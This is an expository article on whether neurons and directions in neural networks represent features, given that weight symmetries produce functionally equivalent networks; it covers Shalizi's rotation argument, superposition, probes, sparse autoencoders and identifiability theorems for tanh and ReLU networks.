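# Whether neurons and learned directions count as representations when other networks would work equally well

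## Neurons, directions and bases in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part influences another, until the outputs are good enough. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, often report that a neuron, or a direction in the space of a network's activations, represents something such as a face, a city or Korean text. One objection is that other networks do the same job without any such neuron or direction. In the notes *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), the statistician Cosma Shalizi imagines a network whose "unit 37" represents the face of one Nonna Anna, and suggests that completely equivalent networks may have no single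 unit for that face. If so, the face is found in one unit only because of how training happened to start. Whether the objection works depends partly on what neurons, directions and bases are, and on how researchers assign meanings to them.

### A layer as a list of numbers

A hidden layer is a layer between the input and the output. Each of its units takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For a given input, the outputs of a layer's *d* units, called activations, form a vector **h** = (h₁, …, h_d). A neuron is one coordinate of this vector.

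A direction is a weighted combination of the coordinates, and its value on an input is the sum of each activation times its weight. A neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, as *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) explains for students. So "this neuron represents dogs" is a claim about an unusually simple direction.

A basis is a set of directions in which one can write every activation vector of the layer in exactly one way. The neurons form a basis, and there are infinitely many others. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and on some picture their values are 3 and 1, so **h** = (3, 1). Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The new basis directions are **u₁** = (1, 1)/√2 and **u₂** = (−1, 1)/√2, where dividing by √2 gives each a length of 1. The same activation vector has these coordinates on the new axes:

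- along **u₁**: (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83
- along **u₂**: (−3 + 1)/√2 ≈ −1.41

The original activations can be recovered from the new coordinates: 2.83**u₁** − 1.41**u₂** = (2, 2) + (1, −1) = (3, 1). The next layer can also compute the same weighted sums from the new coordinates. If one of its units gives the two neurons weights of 2 and −1, its weighted sum is 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. On the new axes those weights become 0.71 and −2.12, and the sum is 0.71·2.83 + 2.12·1.41, which is again 5.

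The choice of axes changes which things look simple. Suppose this layer marks dogs by raising both neurons equally, and snow by raising the second neuron while lowering the first. Each neuron then reacts to both dogs and snow, while the rotated axes give one coordinate for dogs and another for snow. Weighted sums alone give no reason to prefer either description, but a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately can give one, by making the neurons a *privileged* basis.

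### The parts of a transformer

Much of the evidence about directions comes from transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. Each layer reads the token's current vector through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back to the vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this vector, called the residual stream, as a running sum. It carries information between layers but does no processing itself.

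Two kinds of layer write to the residual stream. Attention layers consist of several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's residual stream to another's. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately. They map the stream into a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, apply a nonlinear function to each neuron, and map the result back. A "neuron" in a language model usually means one of these MLP neurons. Each layer adds more of them, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, there are 100 times as many neurons before that point as the stream has dimensions, and as many again after it.

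Rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. In theory, then, the stream's coordinates are no more special than any other directions. However, Anthropic's *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that they are special in practice, and tentatively attributes this to the optimizer used in training.

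Training starts from random weights. The computer generates these weights, and often the order of the training data, from a number called the seed. Two runs with the same design and data but different seeds generally end with different weights, even when the trained networks behave almost identically.

### Local and distributed codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes local from distributed codes. In a local code, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities.

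Their case for distributed codes rests largely on generalization. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. With a distributed code, learning this changes the outgoing connections of all the units in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of those units, so the network also becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions. With a local code, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections doesn't affect the gorilla unit, so the designer has to add another process to generalize from chimpanzees to gorillas.

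Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, went further and made this a hypothesis about the mind's intuitive processing. On this hypothesis, patterns over many units carry the meanings of ordinary concepts, and individual units have no meanings at the level of words. In one of his examples, a model that forms the past tense of English verbs, the verb "go" is a large pattern rather than a single unit. The pattern is over very fine features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

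A distributed code can also have single meaningful directions, because a code is local or distributed only relative to a basis. The dogs-and-snow code above is distributed over the neurons but fully local on the rotated axes. Finding that a concept involves hundreds of neurons therefore doesn't settle whether a single direction tracks it.

### Features as linear directions

Real networks contain neurons that resemble the jumbled ones in the example. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*, and a neuron with one meaning *monosemantic*.

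Researchers usually call what a neuron or direction represents a *feature*, meaning a property of the input or the task. Stricter definitions have run into problems. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only properties that humans can understand count, the definition excludes anything a network has learned that people have not discovered. They mostly use the third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admit it is slightly circular. It also assumes something about what other networks would learn. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, instead define features as the units of a network's representations that do not break down into simpler independent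 factors.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features as directions in activation space. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, each feature *i* has a direction W_i, and when features are present to degrees x₁, x₂ and so on, the layer's activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear. A feature can still be a highly nonlinear function of the input, as whether a picture contains a dog is of its pixels. The best-known evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

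The hypothesis has become very popular. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count 2 new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The strong form of the hypothesis is that all the features a network uses are linear directions, and the weak form is that some are. The strong form looks false, because several language models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak form is hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis unless it specifies a model, layer, feature and dataset.

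A small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello shows how much the choice of feature matters. Researchers tried to read the colour of the stone on each square from a weighted sum of the model's activations, and got 62–75% accuracy. When they instead tried to read whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99% in the fourth layer. The network had linear directions for whose stone was on each square, but not for the stone's colour.

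### Superposition

Even if features are directions, a rotation cannot eliminate polysemantic neurons when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. They trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them with a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon.

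The opposite pairs show why rarity helps. The two features in a pair share one line and point in opposite directions. When only the second is active, the readout for the first is negative, and the ReLU turns it into the correct answer, zero. Errors occur only when both are active together and partly cancel, which seldom happens if both are rare. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so (with directions of length 1) a fully active feature adds about 0.31 to its neighbour's readout. The network has to tolerate that interference or filter it out. Interference is easier to keep small in layers with many dimensions, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

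Five feature directions in a plane are not a basis. Many weighted sums of them give the same vector, and no choice of axes gives each feature its own coordinate. Knowing that few features are active at once narrows down the possible sums.

These were toy networks on artificial data, and superposition is not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a small example without it. Take a model with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model can predict that feature's token with certainty, but must otherwise split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for the first two features, the model always splits its probability between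 two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. A polysemantic neuron may therefore be a sign of superposition, of features that don't align with individual neurons, or simply of what the training objective rewards.

### How a neuron or direction gets its label

The simplest way to conclude that a neuron represents X is to run many inputs through the network, collect those that activate the neuron most, and look for what they have in common. With a linear probe, the researcher instead starts with a property, labels inputs for it, and fits a direction whose value predicts the label. An accurate probe shows that a weighted sum of activations can recover the information, but not that the network uses it. Testing for use requires an intervention. Ablation removes a neuron or direction, for instance by setting its value to zero, and checks which outputs change. Steering adds a vector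 to the activations. When researchers at Anthropic amplified a direction linked to the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, its answers shifted towards the topic of the bridge. All four methods connect a state inside the network (which philosophers call the vehicle) with something it is supposed to be about (the content).

Results from probes and from steering do not automatically support each other. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a probe's weights and a steering vector are both lists of *d* numbers but transform differently under a change of basis. A rotation changes both in the same way, but rescaling does not. If the first coordinate of the two-neuron layer is doubled, so that (3, 1) becomes (6, 1), a steering vector (1, 1) must become (2, 1) to keep the same effect, while a probe with weights (1, 1) must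 become (½, 1) to still give the value 4. "The direction for X" can therefore mean either the probe's weights or the steering vector, and a study that finds one has not yet found the other.

Probes also need someone to choose the property in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Its encoder, a linear map followed by a ReLU, computes how active each dictionary entry is, and its decoder adds the corresponding directions, weighted by those activities. Training penalizes both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total activity of the entries, and the second penalty pushes most entries to zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. They trained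 dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries and studied one with 4,096 most closely. Someone then has to interpret the entries, usually by looking at the inputs that activate them most.

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a single state, while a transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and learns to predict its output, using a much wider set of units of which only a few are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) explains that a direction found by a sparse autoencoder typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes it very hard to trace how one such direction gives rise to another across an MLP layer. Replacing the layer with a transcoder makes it possible to trace the connections between individual units. This requires many units, and the transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have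 163,840 each. The original model stays frozen while they are trained, so all of these units are part of the transcoders rather than the original model.

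## The argument that equally good solutions make features arbitrary

Shalizi's argument in *Symmetries of Neural Networks* starts from the fact that different sets of weights can produce the same outputs. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, leaves every output unchanged. Statisticians would say that the weights are only partly identified, because even unlimited data on inputs and outputs would not reveal which of the equivalent sets the network has. Shalizi suspects that equivalent networks can differ in many more ways than this, and that networks have something like the "rotation problem" of factor analysis, an old method for finding hidden causes behind test scores. If so, an equivalent network could lack the unit for Nonna Anna's face.

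### Different hidden units, same outputs

Shalizi's example is a linear network with one hidden layer. It multiplies the input vector **x** by a matrix **u** to get the hidden activations, then multiplies those by a matrix **v** to get the output, **vux**. For any invertible matrix **r** (one whose effect another matrix, **r**⁻¹, undoes), replacing **u** with **ru** and **v** with **vr**⁻¹ gives the output **vr**⁻¹**rux**. This equals **vux** because **r**⁻¹ and **r** cancel.

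Suppose a tiny network of this kind scores photographs for a family album. Input x₁ is 1 if Nonna Anna is in the picture and 0 if not, and input x₂ is 1 if the picture was taken outdoors and 0 if not. Two hidden units copy the inputs, and the output weights are (3, 1), so the score is 3x₁ + x₂. Let **r** have the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Its inverse has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). In the new network, unit 1 computes x₁ + x₂, unit 2 computes x₁ + 2x₂, and the output weights become (5, −2).

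| Photograph | Original hidden units | New hidden units | Score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, indoors | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 3 |
| Outdoors, no Anna | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| Anna, outdoors | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 4 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

In the original network, unit 1 is active exactly when Anna is in the picture. In the new one, neither unit tracks whether she is. For instance, unit 1 has the same value for an indoor picture of Anna as for an outdoor picture without her.

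Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, point out that a neuron in such a network could represent any feature without affecting the outputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, give an extreme example. For a two-layer linear network that had to link items to positions in a hierarchy, they found weights that achieved the lowest possible error and arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant.

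The same cancellation works in larger networks wherever the next layer applies a linear map to the activations. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) describes this freedom in general terms. Researchers at Anthropic tested it by adjusting a transformer's normalization layers to treat all axes alike, then randomly rotating the whole residual stream. The rotation barely changed the model's loss, which varied much more between seeds.

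Shalizi acknowledges that the linear case is far from most networks, and calls the expectation that equivalent weights form continuous sets "a hunch, not a result". Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that nonlinear networks also have symmetries that reshape the hidden layer while preserving the function. These symmetries don't generally include every invertible matrix, though.

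### The rotation problem in factor analysis

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that schoolchildren's grades in different subjects were correlated, and proposed that a single hidden factor, general intelligence, explained why. Larger sets of tests didn't fit one factor, so Louis Thurstone and others introduced several. In the lecture notes *Factor Analysis* (2010), Shalizi writes the model as **X** = **Fw** + **ε**. Each person's test scores **X** are weighted sums of their hidden factor scores **F**, plus noise **ε**. The weights **w** are called the "loadings" of the tests on the factors. If the factors are uncorrelated, and they and the test scores all have a variance of 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on each factor, added up over the factors.

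Say there are two factors, verbal and mathematical ability. A reading test has loadings of 0.8 and 0 on them, an arithmetic test has 0 and 0.8, and a test of word problems has 0.6 and 0.6. The model predicts a correlation of 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.48 between reading and word problems, and 0 between reading and arithmetic.

Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives two new factors that look like a general ability and a leaning towards numbers over words. Reading has loadings of 0.57 and −0.57 on them, arithmetic has 0.57 and 0.57, and word problems have 0.85 and 0. The predicted correlation between reading and word problems is still 0.57 · 0.85 = 0.48, and the one between reading and arithmetic is still 0 because the two products cancel. Psychologists therefore can't tell from the test scores whether children have two separate abilities or one ability and a leaning. Shalizi asks in the notes "how on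 Earth can we interpret" the factors if psychologists can rotate them as they like without consequences.

A partial answer to this argument is that the data can favour particular axes if the factors are independent and don't follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). Anderson and Rubin proved in 1956 that all rotations fit equally well if the factors are Gaussian. But as Rohe and Zeng emphasize in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020), the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables that looks the same after every rotation. When they plotted the main components of word use in 300,000 *New York Times* articles, the points formed streaks radiating from the centre, and a standard rotation method called Varimax lined the axes up with the streaks. Shalizi argues in *Factor Models in Statistics* (2015) that it's reasonable to prefer such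 axes where they exist, but that someone who picked other axes "would still not be wrong", though their description would be more complicated.

One weakness of the comparison with neural networks is that a network's hidden units can be inspected, while nobody observes the factors behind test scores. Psychologists have to infer those factors from the scores, and the rotation problem limits what they can infer. But anyone with the original album network can check that unit 1 copies x₁, even if many other networks would have given the same outputs. So the rotation problem applies to neural networks only if what a network represents is supposed to depend on its outputs alone.

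### The premises

Shalizi concludes that if networks have something like the rotation problem, researchers shouldn't read individual units as representing particular features, even when those features strongly activate them. Shalizi, who learned about neural networks in the early 1990s, when students heard that representations were distributed, compares such readings to the "grandmother cell", an imagined neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. Shalizi's weaker, fallback conclusion is that unit 37 does represent Nonna (Grandma) Anna's face in this network, but only by chance, because of its starting weights.

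Written out, the argument for the strong conclusion needs three premises:

1. Other networks do the same job without this unit or direction.
2. Which of these networks training finds is a matter of luck.
3. What is luck in this way is not a fact about what the network represents.

The weaker conclusion depends only on the first two premises. Shalizi never states premise 3, and the fallback position in effect rejects it by allowing that the unit represents the face even though the unit is there by chance.

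"The same job" in premise 1 could mean computing the same function or only performing equally well. The two album networks are functionally equivalent, meaning they agree on every possible input, while other networks are only equally good. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits, then altered it until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants. They required the altered network to give every training image the same label as before, but it could still label new images differently. In a separate test, changes that preserved the function exactly could still make the similarities between hidden representations stop reflecting the task.

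This ambiguity can hide a gap in the argument. The matrix algebra supports premise 1 for functionally equivalent networks. The obvious evidence for premise 2 is that training with another seed gives different hidden units, but retrained networks are usually equally good without being functionally equivalent.

In the linear case the gap can be closed. Suppose **r** is a rotation, and plain gradient descent starts from **ru** and **vr**⁻¹ instead of **u** and **v**. Every training step then rotates in the same way, so training ends at the rotated version of the same network. If the starting weights in each layer are independent draws from one bell curve, the rotated start is as likely as the original. Whether Anna gets her own unit is therefore a matter of luck here, and it is very unlikely, because almost every rotation mixes her with something else. But this also counts against premise 2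 elsewhere, because if researchers regularly find clean units in real networks, something other than luck is probably making them more likely.

Training may also leave less to chance than the algebra suggests. Braun and colleagues compared how well equally accurate linear networks withstand small random errors in their weights. In the most robust networks, the training data alone determine how similar any two inputs' hidden representations are, so these networks can differ only by rotations and reflections of the whole layer. Requiring robustness to noisy inputs, or good performance on new data, doesn't narrow the solutions this way.

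Yao and colleagues defend something close to premise 3. They argue that if a change of weights preserves the function but alters some quantity measured inside the network, that quantity belongs to the particular weights rather than to the model. They accept the objection that training returns one specific set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the network someone has. They ask only that researchers show that a property is stable across seeds before attributing it to anything more general than one training run. So premise 3 is plausible for claims about the function, or about what networks trained this way have in common. But it needs support from a theory of representation before it applies to a claim about what unit 37 does in one network.

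### Three senses of "arbitrary"

It's tempting to sum all this up by saying that the feature is arbitrary, but that could mean at least three things.

An *arbitrary labelling* is a difference only in names or order. If unit 37 tracks Anna's face and someone swaps it with unit 12, along with both units' connections, a single unit still tracks her face, but it is now unit 12. The swap shows that the number 37 has no significance, which nobody disputes, but it supports neither of Shalizi's conclusions.

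An *arbitrary convention* is one that a system uses even though another would have worked equally well. Britain could have chosen to drive on the right, but a driver there still has to keep left. Biologists argue about whether the genetic code is similarly arbitrary. In the album network, the output weights (3, 1) suit hidden units that copy the inputs. If those weights were applied to the new network's hidden values for Anna indoors, (1, 1), the score would be 4 rather than 3. The output layer depends on the existing arrangement of the hidden units, however it came about.

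A description is *arbitrary* when the observer chooses it and nothing in the system favours that choice. For example, a psychologist can rotate the factors behind a set of test scores without changing anything about the children who took the tests. The same problem can arise in a neural network whose weights are fixed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a small network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then searched exhaustively for explanations. Many different parts of the network computed XOR perfectly on their own, and two different algorithms both passed a strict causal test. All of these explanations were of the same trained network, so chance differences in training can't account for them. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be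 unique, or only has to help people predict and control the network.

Shalizi's weaker conclusion requires only that the network's convention be arbitrary, in that it keeps the face in one unit but could have spread it over many. The strong conclusion requires the description itself to be arbitrary, with nothing in the network that favours reading it unit by unit. The algebra alone doesn't establish which conclusion is right, because inserting **r** can mean building a different network or describing the same one in new coordinates. In a purely linear network nothing favours the units' own axes, which gives the strong conclusion some support, but a nonlinear function can make the neurons a privileged basis. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) speculate in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that the symmetries of ReLU networks may even justify studying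 individual neurons. Shalizi remarks that this "sounds exactly backwards", but adds that their findings call for a rethink.

### From neurons to directions

Inserting **r** removed Anna's unit but not her direction. In the new album network, doubling unit 1's activation and subtracting unit 2's gives 1 whenever she is in the picture and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues give the general rule that if an invertible matrix **A** multiplies the activations, multiplying a probe's weights by the transposed inverse of **A** keeps its readings the same. Here that changes the weights of Anna's probe from (1, 0) to (2, −1). Premise 1 therefore fails for directions if the only alternatives are networks that an invertible matrix produces. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) goes further and proves that, under certain technical conditions, an invertible linear map plus a constant shift connects the final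 layers of any two models with the same behaviour.

Where those conditions fail, an equivalent network can lack the direction. In a third album network, unit 1 computes 3x₁ + x₂, unit 2 is always 0, and the output copies unit 1. The scores are the same as before, but no weighted sum of the hidden units isolates Anna's presence, because any sum that includes it gives being outdoors a third as much weight. By the formulas of Braun and colleagues, the album networks that best withstand errors in their weights are rotated and rescaled versions of this one. The direction for Anna can disappear because the task doesn't require a separate output for her. If the network also had to output whether she was in the picture, that output would be a weighted sum of the hidden units, so every equivalent linear network would have a direction for her.

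The angle between two features' directions can differ between equally good networks, even when both networks have a direction for each feature. In the original network, adding Anna to a picture changes the hidden activations by (1, 0), and moving the scene outdoors changes them by (0, 1), so the two directions are perpendicular. In the new network the changes are (1, 1) and (1, 2), which are only about 18 degrees apart.

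A layer with *d* neurons has *d* units to interpret, but infinitely many directions. The original album network has directions for Anna, for being outdoors, for one minus the other, and for every other mixture. The worry about directions is therefore more that the observer's choice among them is arbitrary than that training might have missed one. One way to choose is to pick the direction the next layer uses. In the original album network, that is the direction for the score, 3x₁ + x₂, rather than the one for Anna.

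## Which networks compute exactly the same function

In the linear album network, any invertible matrix could mix the hidden units without changing any score. A nonlinear function between the layers removes most of that freedom. Suppose a layer applies ReLU to two weighted sums. Rotating the pair by 90 degrees before the ReLU turns (0, 1) into (−1, 0), which ReLU then turns into (0, 0). No later matrix can recover the second unit's activity. Premise 1, taken strictly, requires another network that gives the same output on every input but lacks the unit in question. Mathematicians have worked out in some detail when such a network exists.

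### Swaps, sign flips and rescaling

A network with one hidden layer outputs **W₂**σ(**W₁x** + **b**), where σ is the nonlinear function. If invertible matrices **g** and **g′** satisfy σ(**gz**) = **g′**σ(**z**) for every vector **z**, then replacing **W₁**, **b** and **W₂** with **gW₁**, **gb** and **W₂g′**⁻¹ leaves the outputs unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the matrices that satisfy this condition for common nonlinear functions. For tanh (an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1) and ReLU, these matrices combine the changes below, where z is a unit's weighted sum plus its bias and v is its outgoing weight.

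| Change | Works for | Why the output stays the same | Effect on a unit for Anna's face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two units | Any function applied alike to every unit | The order of terms in a sum doesn't matter | Unit 37 becomes unit 12 |
| Flip a unit's sign | tanh | v·tanh(z) = (−v)·tanh(−z) | Strongly negative for her face instead of strongly positive |
| Rescale a unit by λ > 0 | ReLU | v·ReLU(z) = (v/λ)·ReLU(λz) | Activity λ times as large |

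In each case the equivalent network still has a unit that separates pictures of Anna from other pictures. Swapping n tanh units and flipping their signs gives n!·2ⁿ equivalent networks, or 48 for a layer of three. These networks are isolated points in weight space, not the continuous sets that Shalizi expected. Rescaling ReLU units does produce continuous sets, but it changes only the scale of each unit's activity.

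This depends on σ acting on one unit at a time. If σ instead multiplied the whole vector by a number that depended only on the vector's length, it would commute with every rotation. The next layer's weights could then again undo any rotation of the units, leaving the network's function unchanged.

### Reading the weights off the function

Hector Sussmann proved in 1992 that tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant units have no other symmetries. One way to see why is to treat the input as a single complex number t. Tanh goes to infinity at certain complex numbers, called its poles, and a unit v·tanh(wt + b) has poles at t = (−b + iπ(k + ½))/w for every integer k.

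The function 2·tanh(3t + 1) has poles on a vertical line in the complex plane, with real part −1/3 and a spacing of π/3. Near each pole p, the function is roughly (2/3)/(t − p). For a unit v·tanh(wt + b), the spacing is π/|w|, the real part is −b/w, and the coefficient of 1/(t − p) is v/w. Therefore |w| = 3, b/w = 1/3 and v/w = 2/3. Only two units fit these values. One has w = 3, b = 1 and v = 2, and the other has w = −3, b = −1 and v = −2.

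Several units can share poles, but the one with the largest weight among them has a pole that the others can't cancel, unless a second unit has the same weight and bias, or the same two with both signs flipped. *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2020) uses this argument as the first step of a much more general proof.

Charles Fefferman extended Sussmann's result to many layers in 1994, under strict conditions. No bias may be zero, and no two biases in a layer may have the same absolute value. Every unit must connect to every unit in the next layer. The ratio of two weights leaving the same unit must not equal a fraction of whole numbers whose denominator is at most 100 times the square of the next layer's width. Weights drawn at random from a bell curve meet these conditions with probability 1. But Vlačić and Bölcskei object in *Neural Network Identifiability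 for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (2019) that practitioners would hardly call the conditions generic, since they rule out missing connections and zero biases.

Around the same time, Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag published a similar result for recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993). According to Zhao and colleagues, the result requires an activation function that passes through zero with a nonzero slope and no curvature there.

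The 2020 theorem of Vlačić and Bölcskei removes nearly all of Fefferman's conditions. It covers tanh networks of any layout, including ones with connections that skip layers. It requires that every unit contribute to some output, and that no two units with the same inputs have the same weights and bias, or the same with every sign flipped. Any two such networks that compute the same function have the same layout and differ only by swaps and sign flips.

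Premise 1 still fails here when networks have redundant units. If two duplicate units have outgoing weights of 1 and 2, changing these to 10 and −7 leaves the outputs the same, and both units still compute the same thing as before. Merging duplicates and deleting units without influence turns any tanh network into a minimal one, and doesn't change what the remaining units compute. So if the minimal network has a unit for Anna's face, every equivalent tanh network has one too, whatever its size.

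### Extra freedom in ReLU networks

ReLU has no poles, but the output of a ReLU network has creases. A unit ReLU(**w**·**x** + b) creates one where **w**·**x** + b = 0, because that is where it switches on. The position of the crease fixes **w** and b up to a common factor, but it doesn't reveal on which side the unit is active. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, turning a unit round changes the output only by a linear function, and if several units turn round together, those linear functions may cancel. (The same identity holds for GELU and SiLU, smoother functions that are common in language models.)

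Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with three hidden units. These two networks agree on every input:

- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6
- ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

Both networks give −5 for the input (3, 0), for example. But the first unit of the first network is active when x₁ + x₂ is above 2, and its counterpart in the second is active when x₁ + x₂ is below 2. If x₁ + x₂ measured the evidence for Anna's face, the first network's unit would respond to her presence and its counterpart to her absence. This symmetry exists only because the three units' weights add up to zero. Ramakrishnan proves that ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no redundant units have no symmetries except this kind, swaps and rescaling. Any such network has others arbitrarily close to it whose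 only symmetries are swaps and rescaling.

With more layers, a later layer can hide part of what an earlier one does. ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(x − ½) − ½) are the same function, although the inner unit switches on at 0 in one and at ½ in the other, because the outer unit stays off until x reaches 1. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, describe this symmetry and a more disruptive one, which requires a second hidden layer with only one unit. For any numbers u and v,

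ReLU(ReLU(u) − ReLU(v) − 1) = ReLU(ReLU(u − v) − ReLU(−v) − 1).

Suppose u measures the evidence for Anna's face and v measures the evidence that the picture was taken outdoors. The network on the left has a first-layer unit that depends only on u, but the network on the right doesn't, because its first-layer units depend on u − v and −v. If u = 3 and v = −1, the first-layer activities are 3 and 0 on the left and 4 and 1 on the right, and both outputs are 2. Premise 1 depends on there being alternatives like the network on the right.

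Such cases are uncommon among random weights, at least in the networks with two hidden layers that Gegenfurtner and colleagues analyse, where the first hidden layer is no wider than the input. Apart from a negligible set of weights, these networks have extra symmetries in just three situations:

- A second-layer unit has only negative weights and a negative bias, so it is never active.
- A second-layer unit has only positive weights and a positive bias, so it never switches off.
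- Every second-layer unit has a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, and its other weights and its bias are negative.

Their bounds imply that between 62% and 82% of weight settings have no extra symmetry when each hidden layer has three units, and between 99.0% and 99.5% when each has ten. Trained weights aren't random, however, so these percentages may not apply to them. According to Zhao and colleagues, experiments by Grigsby and others found that hidden symmetries become rarer as layers widen but more common as networks deepen.

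Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that if the input and every hidden layer have at least two units, there is a whole region of weight settings where the function determines the weights up to swapping and rescaling units. "Most" in the title refers to layouts (choices of depth and width), not weight settings. For some layouts, Grillo and Montúfar also construct regions where the weights can change in other ways without changing the function, even though no network with fewer units per layer could compute it.

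The comparisons so far are between networks with the same layout. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, also allow the layout to vary. They translate ReLU networks into formulas of a logic in which truth comes in degrees between 0 and 1, much as Claude Shannon translated switching circuits into Boolean logic. Leaving aside degenerate networks, two networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the axioms of this logic can turn one network's formula into the other's. One axiom corresponds to the equality of y + ReLU(x − y) and x + ReLU(y − x), which both give the larger of x and y.

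If extra units are permitted, premise 1 is true of any ReLU unit. Zhang and Bölcskei note, for example, that ReLU(2x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x) + ReLU(−2x) + 1. The original unit is active exactly when x is positive, which is not true of any of the three units on the right. But this alternative needs three units that must cancel exactly to reproduce one, so it is a much less natural rival than a rotated linear network.

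### Attention heads

Transformers contain consecutive linear steps with no nonlinear function between them, so many more linear changes to the weights leave the network's function unchanged. An attention head multiplies each token's vector **x** by a matrix **W**_Q to get a query and by **W**_K to get a key. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how strongly the first token attends to the second. For any invertible matrix **S**, multiplying **W**_Q by **S** and **W**_K by the transposed inverse of **S** leaves every dot product unchanged.

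The head then takes an attention-weighted average of the tokens' values, **W**_V**x**, and a matrix **W**_O writes the result to the residual stream. Averaging is linear, so replacing **W**_V with **SW**_V and **W**_O with **W**_O**S**⁻¹ doesn't change the output either. In *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, François and Ravera (2026) therefore propose working with the products **W**_Qᵀ**W**_K and **W**_O**W**_V, which stay the same under all such changes. If the third coordinate of a head's keys represented plural nouns in one model, for example, it would not do so in another model that computes exactly the same function.

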